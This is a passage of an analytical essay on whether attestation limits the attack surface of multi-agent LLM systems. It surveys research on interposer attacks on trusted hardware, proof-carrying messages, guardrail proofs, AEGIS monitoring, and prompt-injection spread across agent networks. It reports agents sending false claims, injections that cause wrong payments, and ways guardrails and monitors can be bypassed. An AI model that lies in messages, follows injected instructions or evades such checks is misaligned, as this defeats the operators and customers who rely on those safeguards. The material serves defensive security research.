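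Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used physical access instead. Each relied on an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between the processor and a memory module. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses on machines with DDR4 memory, and defeated the protections of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. *WireTap*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted output, so the researchers could compare recordings and recover an SGX attestation key.

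In *TEE.fail*, researchers from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix extended this method to newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted Intel attestation keys and forged evidence for both SGX and TDX. They also showed how an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing. A stolen attestation key also defeats the binding between evidence and channel, because the attacker can sign a report containing the approved measurements and any channel key they choose.

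Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access to the memory hardware. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model. This exclusion may be reasonable for a shop that runs its own agents in a large, well-guarded data centre, since an attacker would have to get into the building and open the right server. It is harder to accept for the rented policy agent if the company that owns the agent also owns the server. The shop wants evidence because it doesn't fully trust that company, and the company can insert an interposer whenever it likes.

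## Checking what a message claims

An agent can run approved software on sound hardware and still send a false message. If the policy agent's model misreads a rule, the agent approves a refund in message 5 that the shop forbids, even though every check on the agent's identity and software succeeds. The supervisor would need evidence for the claim itself. Such evidence exists for some claims because someone other than the sender observed and recorded the event. An Internet-Draft by Sharif treats evidence as a layer separate from identity, authorization and attestation.

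### Signed action receipts

A signed action receipt records a single tool call. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), it has six parts: an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the call's inputs, a hash of the result, the time and a signature. A receipt for the $80 refund would name the payment tool and contain hashes of the payment order and of the payment provider's reply. In Gupta's design, software between the agent and its tools creates the hashes, and a separate service signs the receipt. If the agent signed its own receipts, they would prove only what the agent had reported.

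Receipts can also form a chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source tool that signs and chains an agent's actions, so that changing or removing an entry breaks the chain. But the chain doesn't show actions that nobody recorded, and it stays intact if someone deletes the newest entries.

### A refund request that carries its evidence

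Receipts in a log help an auditor afterwards, but the transaction agent has to decide before it pays. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, in which the sender attaches the relevant records to the message. In the paper's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from api.example.com.

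Agent A has no signing key and can't write to the log. A service called the attesting signer holds the keys, approves or blocks each of A's tool calls, and records it. For important calls, a separate program called an executor runs the call and reports the result directly to the signer. If A runs a command itself and reports that it succeeded, the signer marks the record as A's own report, which can never prove a claim.

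| Claim | Records that can prove it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Alice approved up to $200 on order 81 | Her approval, the request she answered and the action that the request described | The approval alone |
| The refund tests passed | The exact test command and the executor's report that it succeeded | A's own report |
| A fetched the order from api.example.com | A network monitor's record of a connection, or a successful fetch by the executor | A record that A tried to connect |

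Agent B stores the signer's public key in advance and then checks the message without contacting anyone:

1. B verifies the signer's signature on the whole message and confirms that the message is addressed to B and isn't a replay.
2. B checks A's permission, which Alice's approval created. The amount must be at most $200, the order number must be 81, and the permission must not have expired.
3. B checks that each attached record is in the signer's log and belongs to A's current run.
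4. B compares the records with each claim and marks the claim proven, unproven or failed.

Step 3 relies on a Merkle tree. The signer hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and signs that final hash, called the root. To check one record in a log of 1,000, B needs only ten other hashes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. B combines them with the record's own hash and compares the result with the signed root.

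A claim is unproven if it has only A's word behind it, or if its evidence supports only a weaker claim. A claim fails if it is malformed, or if its evidence is invalid or contradicts it. B must reject a message with a failed claim and should treat an unproven claim as A's word.

A genuine record can still mislead B at step 4. Agents name their own calls, so A could give a harmless file read the name "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve it. B therefore needs all three records in the first row of the table to know what she approved. A could also add an ending to a test command so that it reports success even when tests fail. The protocol accepts only plain commands from a fixed list of test programs, but some of these programs have options that skip every test and still report success. B has to decide which exact commands to accept.

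Even a proven claim may not prove everything B needs to know. The connection record shows that A reached api.example.com, but it doesn't show that the figures in the message came from there.

If the refund service's transaction agent required a proven approval for every payment, the false delivery note would fail, because no record shows anyone approving $800. But the policy agent's approval wouldn't count, since this type of claim requires approval by a person. A member of staff would have to approve each refund or issue a general permission, such as one for refunds up to $100. The signer limits such permissions to 24 hours, so staff would have to renew them daily.

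### Which lies the evidence exposed

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs with test suites, web requests, files and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies, such as an invented event, another run's records or an expired permission. He also estimated what other protocols would catch, using models he built from their specifications.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
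|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| A signed Agent Card | 712 |
| The attesting signer's signature on the message, but no evidence | 643 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 |
| SCITT, AP2 and signed requests with replay checks, all together | 365 |
| Proof-carrying messages | 10 |

The protocol rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on outdated evidence. In five, a test suite passed, someone changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

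These ten cases result from a limit on what the protocol can prove. A record shows that something happened, but the sender chooses which records to attach, so the attached records can't show that nothing happened afterwards. Message 3 in the refund service includes the claim that order 4417 has had no earlier refund. The database agent could not prove this with any selection of records, so the transaction agent would have to search a complete list of payments itself. Ghosh suggests that receivers also refuse evidence above a certain age, which shortens the time during which they would accept an outdated record.

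Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and the final version of the protocol missed two. The missed targets were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had independent evidence. The protocol proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4 percent, because it treated two genuine fetches as failures when the website returned a "not found" error. It met the other two targets, as it proved none of the 72 claims backed only by an agent's own report, and two separately written verification programs agreed on every message.

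The comparison with other protocols makes Ghosh's look better than it is. He chose the kinds of lies in the benchmark, and 450 of the lies concerned tests, network connections and files, which payment mandates don't cover. He also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 lies, including an approval for $5 used to request $50, and Ghosh then changed the rules to stop most of them. The final score therefore measures performance on attacks he already knew about. The design seems practical. Each check takes about a millisecond and a message with one claim takes up 4 to 6 kilobytes, though the sender waits about a second for the signer to update the log's root.

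All of this depends on the signer. Anyone who steals its key can forge messages, permissions and records. The executor and the network monitor must also be trustworthy. If the monitor reports a connection that never took place, the signer will record the false report, and B will mark the claim proven.

### When three signatures count as one source

A receiver can depend less on a single party by asking several. Suppose the transaction agent asks the database agent, the customer-facing agent and a new accounts agent for the price of order 4417. All three send signed statements that it cost $800. But each looked up the price in the same order database, so an attacker who changed one entry there has falsified all three statements.

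Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count sources in a way that exposes this. For each statement, they list the parties that could each falsify it alone:

- Database agent's statement: {database agent, order database}
- Customer-facing agent's statement: {customer-facing agent, order database}
- Accounts agent's statement: {accounts agent, order database}

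The count is the smallest number of parties an attacker must corrupt to have at least one from every list (in mathematics, the size of a minimum hitting set). Here the count is one, because the order database is on all three lists. If the card company confirms the price from its own records, that adds a fourth list containing only the card company, and the count rises to two.

Dependence can lower the count even if no single source is common to all the statements. With the lists {X, Y}, {Y, Z} and {X, Z}, no party appears in all three, but any two parties between them appear in every list, so the three statements count as two.

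A receiver also has to decide what to do when statements conflict. Pandey and colleagues prove that it can safely act only if exactly one action fits the statements under the assumed limit on corrupted parties. Suppose the limit is one:

| Statements about the price | What one corrupted party could explain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $80 and $800, independent | Either statement could be false | Refuse |
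| $80, $80 and $800, all independent | Only the $800 statement could be false | Use $80 |
| $80, $80 and $800, where both $80 statements come from one database | The database or the $800 source could be false | Refuse |

A receiver with N independent sources, at most k of them corrupted, can always recover the true value if N is greater than 2k. Tolerating one corrupted source takes three sources, and tolerating two takes five. If the receiver instead acts only when all N agree, an attacker must corrupt all N to get a false value accepted but needs only one to block the action. When a value has only one source, no rule for counting sources can make it safe to use, so Pandey and colleagues require a trusted anchor, such as a list of approved bank accounts that the attacker can't change.

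Independent sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, for evidence of which code repository each came from. About 16 percent seemed to have three sources: the registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the repository itself. But GitHub produced the signed records through its build service and also hosted the repositories, so an attacker who compromised one repository could falsify both the record and the statement. None of the packages had three independent sources, and about 90 percent of the well-documented ones had two. In a database of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about three-quarters had a single issuing authority and about 15 percent had three or more. These counts are upper limits on the number of independent sources, because authorities may share information in ways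 the researchers couldn't see.

The researchers also tested the method on payments with five models. Each payment drew on five documents, and in 54 of the 80 trials per model, one document contained a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every injection. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the wrong payment in 72 to 100 percent of the attacks when one agent read all the documents together. When the model read each document separately and fixed software compared the answers, no wrong payment went through, and the software refused at most 4 percent of legitimate payments. However, zero failures in 54 attacks is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 percent, and the attackers in these trials didn't adapt to the defence.

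Reading documents separately stops an injection in one from affecting how the model reads another, but the readings aren't fully independent, because the same model could misread all five documents in the same way. The method also relies on accurate lists of who could falsify what. These are hard to draw up for agents that communicate over A2A, since the protocol hides their tools and data sources. Counting sources this way also shows a weakness in proof-carrying messages. The signer could falsify any record in its log, so three records from that log count as one source.

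### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company that rents out a policy agent might promise that every answer is checked by a guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The shop can't see whether the company switched the guardrail on. Checking the agent's full configuration would require approved values for parts the company keeps secret.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the guardrail but not the agent. The company puts an open-source guardrail and the program around it in a trusted execution environment, which measures both when they load. It then adds its private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the surrounding program. With each response, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and response. The shop can compute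 the expected measurement from the public code, so it can confirm that this guardrail handled this answer without seeing the agent's prompt.

The system was built for OpenClaw agents using GPT-5.1 on Amazon's cloud. Verification detected changed guardrail code in all 10 attempts and an altered proof or response in all 200. The agent and the guardrail took 25 to 38 percent longer to run inside the protected environment than outside it. Producing a proof added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, because the whole environment has to fit in memory.

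The proof doesn't make the guardrail accurate. In these tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of unsafe material, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81 percent of false statements. A dishonest company can also study the public code and design an agent that gets around it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts and other material that can't execute. They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

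The tests also show how narrow the attested part can be. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the hardware measured the code that called the service, not the model that made the decision. The shop would have to trust that service as well as the hardware.

### Checking actions against the authorized job

AEGIS, described in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), monitors what an agent does after it starts. It is designed for shared research computers, where an agent can usually access everything its user may read. A prompt injection can therefore cause an agent assigned to analyse one genetic dataset to open the user's other projects.

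Before the agent starts, the operator limits which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which programs it may run and how much data it may send. Monitoring code in the computer's operating system records these actions and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the report with the limits and can slow the agent's job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or end it. It also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards without permission to share data. This rule could reveal an undeclared channel like the message board in the Hugging Face incident, if the messages passed through monitored files.

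AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials. Two types planted instructions in shared files, one compromised a tool, and one used two agents together to smuggle data out. Three simpler defences each caught at most two of the four types, and another, which analysed each agent separately, caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows with 42 actions, but that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent. In a separate set of controlled tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with a filter for known injection phrases that is off by default.

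Detection took about half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second reporting interval. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes in that time. That is a minor leak from a large genetic database, but it is enough data for a payment order.

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | A named guardrail processed this response | The agent's files, connections, programs and data volumes |
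| Who has to trust whom | The user trusts the hardware and any outside services | The operator trusts its own operating system, monitoring code and job scheduler |
| When it works | Before the response reaches the user | Shortly after a forbidden action |
| What gets through | Anything the guardrail misses | Anything the limits allow |

For the refund service, the last row matters most. An $80 refund and an $800 refund use the same program to contact the same payment provider, so the limits that AEGIS monitors can't distinguish them. A guardrail could compare the amount with the order record, and the proof would then show that the comparison took place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as strong as the limits, and recommend that people review those limits where security is critical.

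### Facts and judgements

The refund service's messages mix claims that a record can settle with claims that it can't.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Order 4417 cost $80 | The shop's payment record or the card company's |
| The rules allow refunds within 30 days | The shop's current rules |
| The shop has paid no earlier refund | A complete payment log |
| The headphones arrived broken | No existing record, though an inspection might |
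| Refunding this customer is a good decision | No record |

The fourth claim concerns a fact that nobody recorded. The shop could get evidence to check by asking for a photograph or for the headphones back. The last claim is a judgement that depends on how the shop weighs $80 against the chance of fraud and the value of a satisfied customer, so two honest managers with the same information could disagree.

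A signature on a judgement still has some use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust*, it guarantees who made the judgement, but not that the judgement is wise. The shop can also keep a record of the information the agent had, which helps if the recommendation turns out badly.

Adding more sources doesn't solve the problem either. Pandey and colleagues' proof assumes that every honest source reports the same true value, so a source that disagrees must be mistaken or corrupt. That assumption works for the price of an order, but if five agents disagree about whether a plan is wise, the minority may have different priorities. Even if all five agree, they may share a model and its blind spots.

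Receivers can still separate the factual parts of a judgement from the rest. Suppose an agent recommends moving the order database to a new server tonight. Records can establish that a backup exists, that the tests passed and that few customers ordered at that hour last week. Someone has to decide whether the move is worth the risk of an interruption. If the agent asks Alice and she approves the move, a proof-carrying message can show that she did, but not that she read the test results first.

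## Whether attestation can bound the growth

The claim that attestation "bounds" the growth of the attack surface can mean three different things.

| What has a limit | What attestation contributes | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted channels | Receivers refuse agents whose software nobody has approved | If all n agents pass, all n(n − 1) channels stay open |
| Checking work | One appraisal per agent, with a result the agent can reuse | Quick signature checks on every channel |
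| Harm from one compromised agent | Evidence that the software enforcing the agent's limits is running | Harm within those limits |

Limiting admission keeps unapproved agents out, but a mesh of 100 approved agents has as many channels as a mesh of 100 unchecked ones. The work of checking agents can realistically be limited. In Li and colleagues' tests of AEGIS, the verifier used 0.039 percent of a processor with reports every second, and never more than 0.44 percent at the other intervals. But a shop can check all its agents with little computation and still pay out $800 because of a false delivery note.

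A limit on harm is the strongest of the three. If one compromised agent can do only a fixed amount of harm, regardless of the system's size, n agents expose the system to at most n times that amount.

### The argument

The argument that attestation achieves this has five premises:

1. The number of usable channels grows with the square of the number of agents.
2. Each usable channel adds exposure.
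3. Attestation removes the exposure of any channel it covers.
4. Attestation covers every usable channel.
5. The parties and hardware that attestation relies on don't fail together.

If all five are true, the channels no longer add exposure. Only the agents' own exposure is left, so the total grows no faster than n.

This conclusion holds only if attestation removes all of a channel's exposure. If it removed 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent would still grow with the square of n. A partial defence changes the growth rate only if the exposure it leaves on each channel shrinks as the system grows. The argument also assumes that the agents' own exposure grows no faster than n.

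### Whether channels multiply and add exposure

The first premise is true for a mesh, and a shared store can turn almost any design into a mesh, as the package store did before the attack on Hugging Face. The premise is false for a star, or for a system in which each agent has at most four partners. A developer who can enforce such a limit can keep the number of channels from growing with the square of n, with or without attestation. The premise is therefore best read as applying to systems without an effective limit.

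Each additional channel probably increases exposure, since an attacker who can influence it has one more thing to try. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) adds that an agent with only a fragment of the context can't easily tell whether a web address is the one the user asked for.

However, extra channels can also carry corrections, which is why corrupting one channel in *MESA* succeeded less often in the mesh than in the chain. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) raises a further objection, using a model of how a false claim spreads. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its partners, adding partners weakens every link. The paper proves that the number of links then has no effect on whether a new error starts to multiply.

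Software agents rarely have such a fixed budget, because they can message ten partners almost as easily as one. Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running grok-4.3, with a fixed amount of exposure on each link. Agents that heard a false claim from a neighbour adopted it a third of the time, however many links the network had. The first agent therefore directly misled an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two partners, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. When the researchers let the errors spread fully on 12 tasks, 20 percent of the other agents adopted the claim with two partners each, and 33 percent did with either four or five. More links increased the spread up to a point, so the second premise is plausible for such systems but isn't a general law.

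### What attestation removes from a channel

The third premise is best supported for impersonation, where cryptographers have studied how security changes as connections multiply. A security proof for a protocol such as TLS shows that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that is believed to be hard. The proof can weaken as the number of sessions (separate connections) grows. *On the Tight Security of TLS 1.3* (Diemert and Jager, 2020) reports that earlier proofs for the current version of TLS lost security in proportion to the square of the total number of sessions, so a million sessions weakened the guarantee by a factor of about a trillion. This loss was a gap in the proofs, and no one knew how to exploit it in an attack.

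A proof without this loss is called tight. *Tightly-Secure Authenticated Key Exchange* (Bader, Hofheinz and colleagues) presented the first protocol of this type whose security doesn't degrade with more users or sessions. *Tighter Proofs for the SIGMA and TLS 1.3 Key Exchange Protocols* (Davis and Günther, 2020) then gave tight proofs for TLS 1.3. The guarantee against an attacker who has to break the cryptography therefore doesn't weaken as channels multiply. If each agent also binds its attestation evidence to its channel's key, the receiver learns what software held that key when the hardware took its measurement.

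Attestation does not establish that a message is true or harmless. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a system for confining rogue agents, states that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that measured software remains uncompromised. Forough and colleagues explain why this matters more for agents than for ordinary online services. An ordinary service's logic is fixed in its code, so measuring the code helps predict how the service will behave. Text that an agent reads can change what the agent does next without changing the measurement.

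A defender of the third premise could argue for attesting more than the agent's program. Attestation can show that a guardrail processed a response or that software outside the model enforces a refund limit, and proof-carrying messages can add evidence for particular claims. But in each case the guardrail, limit or record stops the attack, and attestation only shows that it is in place. The premise is close to true for impersonation, partly true for altered software and false for misleading content.

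### An invented example with 100 agents

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the three kinds of attack combine. Suppose 100 agents form a mesh with 9,900 directed channels. An attacker tries impersonation, altered software and misleading content once each on every channel, and each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success. The expected number of successes is 9,900 × 3 × 0.001 = 29.7. Suppose also that attestation stops all impersonation and altered software but has no effect on misleading content.

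| Expected successes | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh without attestation | 29.7 | 119.4 |
| Mesh with perfect attestation | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Four partners each, without attestation | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Four partners each, with perfect attestation | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Perfect attestation removes two-thirds of the successful attacks, but the rest still quadruple when the number of agents doubles. If each agent is limited to four partners, 100 agents have 400 channels, and doubling the number of agents only doubles the successful attacks. In this example, a partner limit without attestation allows far fewer successful attacks than attestation without a partner limit.

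### Counting faults instead of channels

The example treats each channel as an independent risk, which is unrealistic for altered software. An attacker who replaces the supervisor's program causes one fault that affects every channel the supervisor can write to. If each of the 100 agents has a 0.001 chance of running altered software, the expected number of altered agents is 0.1. Each agent has 99 outgoing channels, so the expected number of affected channels is still 9.9. But while independent risks would make at least one successful attack almost certain, here there is a 90 percent chance that no agent is altered and a small chance that 99 or more channels are affected at once. Attestation suits this kind of fault well because the shop can check for it with 100 appraisals instead of 9,900.

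Misleading content also tends to enter at particular points, such as the delivery note. *From Monoliths to Swarms* describes each additional agent as one more point where adversarial content can enter. Jamshidi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the probability of compromise with seven agents was close to what seven independent faults would produce. If entry points grow only in proportion to the number of agents, total exposure may seem to do the same, even without attestation.

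That doesn't follow, because the harm from each entry depends on how far the compromise spreads. In the earlier model of spread, in which each message to a partner works with a probability of 0.02, one compromised agent leads to an average of about 63 compromised agents in a mesh of 100 and about 192 in a mesh of 200. With four partners each, the average is about 1.09 at either size. Suppose that misleading content gets into each agent with a probability of 0.001:

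| Expected number of compromised agents | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 6.3 | 38 |
| Four partners each | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Doubling the mesh doubles the number of entry points and triples the average size of an outbreak, so the expected damage grows sixfold. In much larger meshes, almost every outbreak reaches almost every agent. Entry points and outbreak size then both grow in proportion to the number of agents, so the expected damage grows with the square of that number. Attesting the agents' software doesn't prevent this, because agents that obey a malicious prompt and pass it on are running the approved software.

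### Covering every usable channel

An operator can try to make the fourth premise true by giving agents no other way to communicate. In *Airlock*, the agent runs in a protected virtual machine that has no network connection or storage device it can use on its own. All its files and network traffic pass through a second protected machine, which keeps logs that the agent can't alter. Firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything except the second machine. A verifier can use attestation to confirm that the two machines belong together. Besides identifying the program, attestation therefore helps show that the program can't bypass the second machine.

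Even this design leaves some routes open. Agents might signal to each other by slowing down a processor they share. *Airlock* also doesn't cover the misuse of remote services that an agent has permission to use, and the package store before the attack on Hugging Face was such a service. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one route doesn't protect a system if the same harm can arrive by another.

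An operator doesn't have to close every route completely. A hidden signal that carries a few bits per second is a poor way to send a long malicious prompt, though it may be enough to leak a password. The fourth premise can therefore be roughly true for prompts in a tightly controlled system. It is much less plausible for agents that browse the web, install packages or work for different companies, because nobody can list all their possible channels.

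A partner limit faces the same difficulty, because an agent with only four approved partners can still reach every other agent that uses the same open message board. The limit also depends on reliable identities. If an agent can register under ten names, a limit of four partners per name allows it 40 partners. The operator needs a registry that ties each agent to an accountable owner, or some other way to stop agents from creating identities for themselves.

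Whether the limit also requires attestation depends on where the operator enforces it. If each agent has a fixed list of four permitted senders and rejects everyone else, authentication may be enough, since an altered agent can't make honest agents that don't list it accept its messages. If partners change during a task, something has to count them. A router outside the agents can do this, but the operator has to trust the router or attest it. If the counter is part of each agent's software, an attacker who alters that software can switch it off, so the other agents need attestation to know that the counter is still running.

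### When the trusted parts fail together

The fifth premise is attractive because attestation relies on only a few parties, and one verifier and one certificate issuer are easier to guard than 100 agents that read whatever customers write. But a single failure can affect every channel. A compromised verifier can approve altered software on all 100 agents, and a thief with the issuer's key can impersonate any of them. Yang and colleagues observe that centralised control can make a system easier to monitor but increase the impact if the control system fails.

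A shared failure can also bring back the growth that attestation was supposed to prevent. If the verifier has a 0.001 chance of being compromised, the expected number of exposed channels is 0.001 × 9,900 = 9.9, and it quadruples when the number of agents doubles. A better-guarded verifier might have a one-in-a-million chance, which reduces the expected number to about 0.01. That number still grows with the square of the number of agents, but it starts so low that the growth may not matter in practice.

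Operators can reduce the risk further by requiring several verifiers to agree, such as two out of three. If each verifier has a 0.001 chance of being compromised and they fail independently, the chance that at least two are compromised is about three in a million. A two-of-three rule also blocks agents less often than a rule that requires all three. If each verifier is offline 1 percent of the time, the first rule would block agents about 0.03 percent of the time and the second about 3 percent. But verifiers that run the same software can share a flaw, so their failures may not be independent.

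Diversifying the hardware is harder. The six platforms that Forough and colleagues compare come from only four companies: Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia. Using several verifiers doesn't protect against a stolen attestation key if they all accept evidence signed with it. If a shop ran half of its 100 agents on Intel processors and half on AMD, a flaw in one company's processors would affect the outgoing channels of 50 agents instead of 100. That would halve the number of channels at risk but not change its growth rate, because the number of hardware makers doesn't increase with the number of agents.

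Zou and colleagues suggest another way to divide trust, which is to use InterSAGE's three placements side by side and use the shared service only for agents within the same organisation. A compromised service would then endanger only that organisation's agents. All the agents would still depend on the registry that signs their identity cards.

### Other ways to limit the harm

Four other kinds of limit can reduce the exposure that attestation leaves, but each makes agents less useful in some way.

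| Limit | What it restricts | Cost in usefulness | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | What one agent can pass to another | Agents miss relevant details | False values in permitted fields |
| Sparse topology | How many agents each one can reach | Agents hear fewer independent opinions | Prompts that work on most partners |
| Narrow permissions | What each agent can do | Agents fail at some legitimate tasks | Harmful actions within the permissions |
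| Selective monitoring | Which channels a detector inspects | False alarms block harmless messages | Attacks on other channels, and those the detector misses |

**Isolation** still allows agents to communicate. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-isolated agent's message as a bounded contribution that can't control the receiver. In the refund service, ordinary software could restrict message 5 to "approve" or "refuse" and an amount, and remove the delivery note from message 3. This would keep the false note from the supervisor, but it would also block a genuine note that might help settle a complaint, such as a request to leave fragile goods with a neighbour. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and privileges between agents may be more durable than filtering prompts alone. They also find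 that research on isolation between agents is less systematic than research on attacks through user input.

Sparse topologies, in which each agent has few partners, can make agents less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculate when the need for accuracy conflicts with limiting the spread of errors. Suppose that 32 agents answer a question, each is independently right 65 percent of the time, and each takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its partners. An agent needs 16 partners to be right 90 percent of the time. With four, it would be right only about 76 percent of the time. If an agent in error misleads an average of 0.04 others through each link, errors die out as long as each agent has fewer than 25 partners, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If the average is 0.08, errors die out only with 12 partners or fewer, so no number of partners meets both requirements.

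The calculation assumes independent opinions, but agents that share a model gain less accuracy from additional partners. Having fewer partners may also reduce accuracy only slightly when agents divide up a task instead of voting on it. The refund service is already arranged as a star, and messages from the customer-facing agent wouldn't make the transaction agent more accurate.

**Narrow permissions** come closest to limiting the harm from one compromised agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools and checks a token before every action. Each time an agent delegates work, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential, but 1.5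 on average with the broker. They emphasise that this reach depends on the delegated task, not the size of the environment.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the scenarios delegated. The environment was also synthetic, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, a company that sells a related product. The tests mainly confirm that the broker enforces the limits it is given. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token, so the limit is only as strong as the attestation of each agent's identity.

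Permissions enforced outside the model also help when another agent makes a bad decision. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studied a system with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. It compared the validator's judgement with a separate layer that authorised actions using signed tokens tied to the task. The separate layer could contain a compromised agent even when the validator's judgement failed. But *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes a similar design, warns that its tools can't compensate for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source.

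In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) measured how much such limits reduce task completion. His system checks each action against the agent's permissions, the declared task and the agent's earlier actions. For example, an agent that has read confidential data may lose the right to send messages outside the company. On a standard set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Under the stricter setting, the rate fell from 68.8 to 50.0 percent in banking, but only from 59.8 to 55.7 percent in travel.

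The system blocked every attempt to send data or money to an attacker in tests where Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Without the system, 75 to 100 percent of these attempts succeeded. But in a second set of tests, 60 percent of the attacks that did direct harm still got through, because each consisted of a single action that the agent had permission to take. An $80 refund for headphones that aren't broken is also a single permitted action.

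**Selective monitoring** relies on some channels being much more critical than others, which *MESA* found to be the case. Monitoring a fixed share of the channels doesn't change the growth rate, since 20 percent of a mesh is 1,980 channels with 100 agents and 7,960 with 200. The workload grows in proportion to the number of agents only if the defender monitors a fixed number of channels per agent, which covers a shrinking share of the mesh as agents are added. False alarms also limit monitoring. In Safin and colleagues' tests, 49 percent of harmless cases triggered an alarm about a hijacked agent, and adding an observer layer reduced this to 7 percent.

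### What researchers have proved

No published theorem appears to prove the whole argument that exposure grows no faster than n when channels are attested, but several results prove parts of it. Tight proofs for TLS cover impersonation, and results about permissions and networks cover some of the harm that attestation doesn't prevent.

Muruaga's theorem concerns a chain of delegation. He defines an agent's blast radius as the set of resources it could affect, given its permissions and remaining budget. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the models gives the second agent only the permissions that the first agent has and the second agent's role allows. Prohibitions on combinations of actions carry over, budget ceilings cannot rise, and whatever the first agent has already used counts against the second. The second agent's blast radius therefore lies within the first's. Because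 this holds for every delegation, the blast radius never grows along the chain.

The proof assumes that an attacker can't forge signatures or compromise the software that makes and enforces these decisions. Muruaga's basic case involves a single compromised agent. The theorem limits what that agent can reach, but it doesn't cover the total harm across a growing number of agents. As with delegation tokens, two agents given the same right to pay a refund could both use it unless they share a budget.

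A second theorem uses the pattern of links between agents. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that in a standard epidemic model, an outbreak dies out if the infection rate divided by the recovery rate is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents are linked. This eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of partners any agent has, so if each agent has at most four, the threshold never falls below 1/4, however many agents join. In a mesh of n agents, where every agent is linked to every other, λ is n − 1, so the threshold approaches zero as the system grows.

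These ideas suggest a more modest argument than the one with five premises. Suppose that each of n agents has at most d partners, that outside content compromises each agent with probability e, and that a compromised agent compromises each partner with probability p. If dp is below 1, a single entry leads to at most 1/(1 − dp) compromised agents on average, as in the earlier model of spread. If permissions limit the harm from each one to h, the expected harm is at most

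n × e × h / (1 − dp).

This limit grows in proportion to n if the other quantities stay fixed. Attestation can help keep d and h fixed by showing that the software enforcing them is running, and it can reduce the part of e that comes from altered software. It does little to reduce p.

The formula also requires that agents have no hidden channels, that one failure doesn't disable all the limits at once, and that p stays below 1/d even for the attacker's best prompt. With four partners, p would have to be below 0.25. The *AgentWorm* attack succeeded more often than that against every model tested, so the formula gives no bound for an attack that effective.
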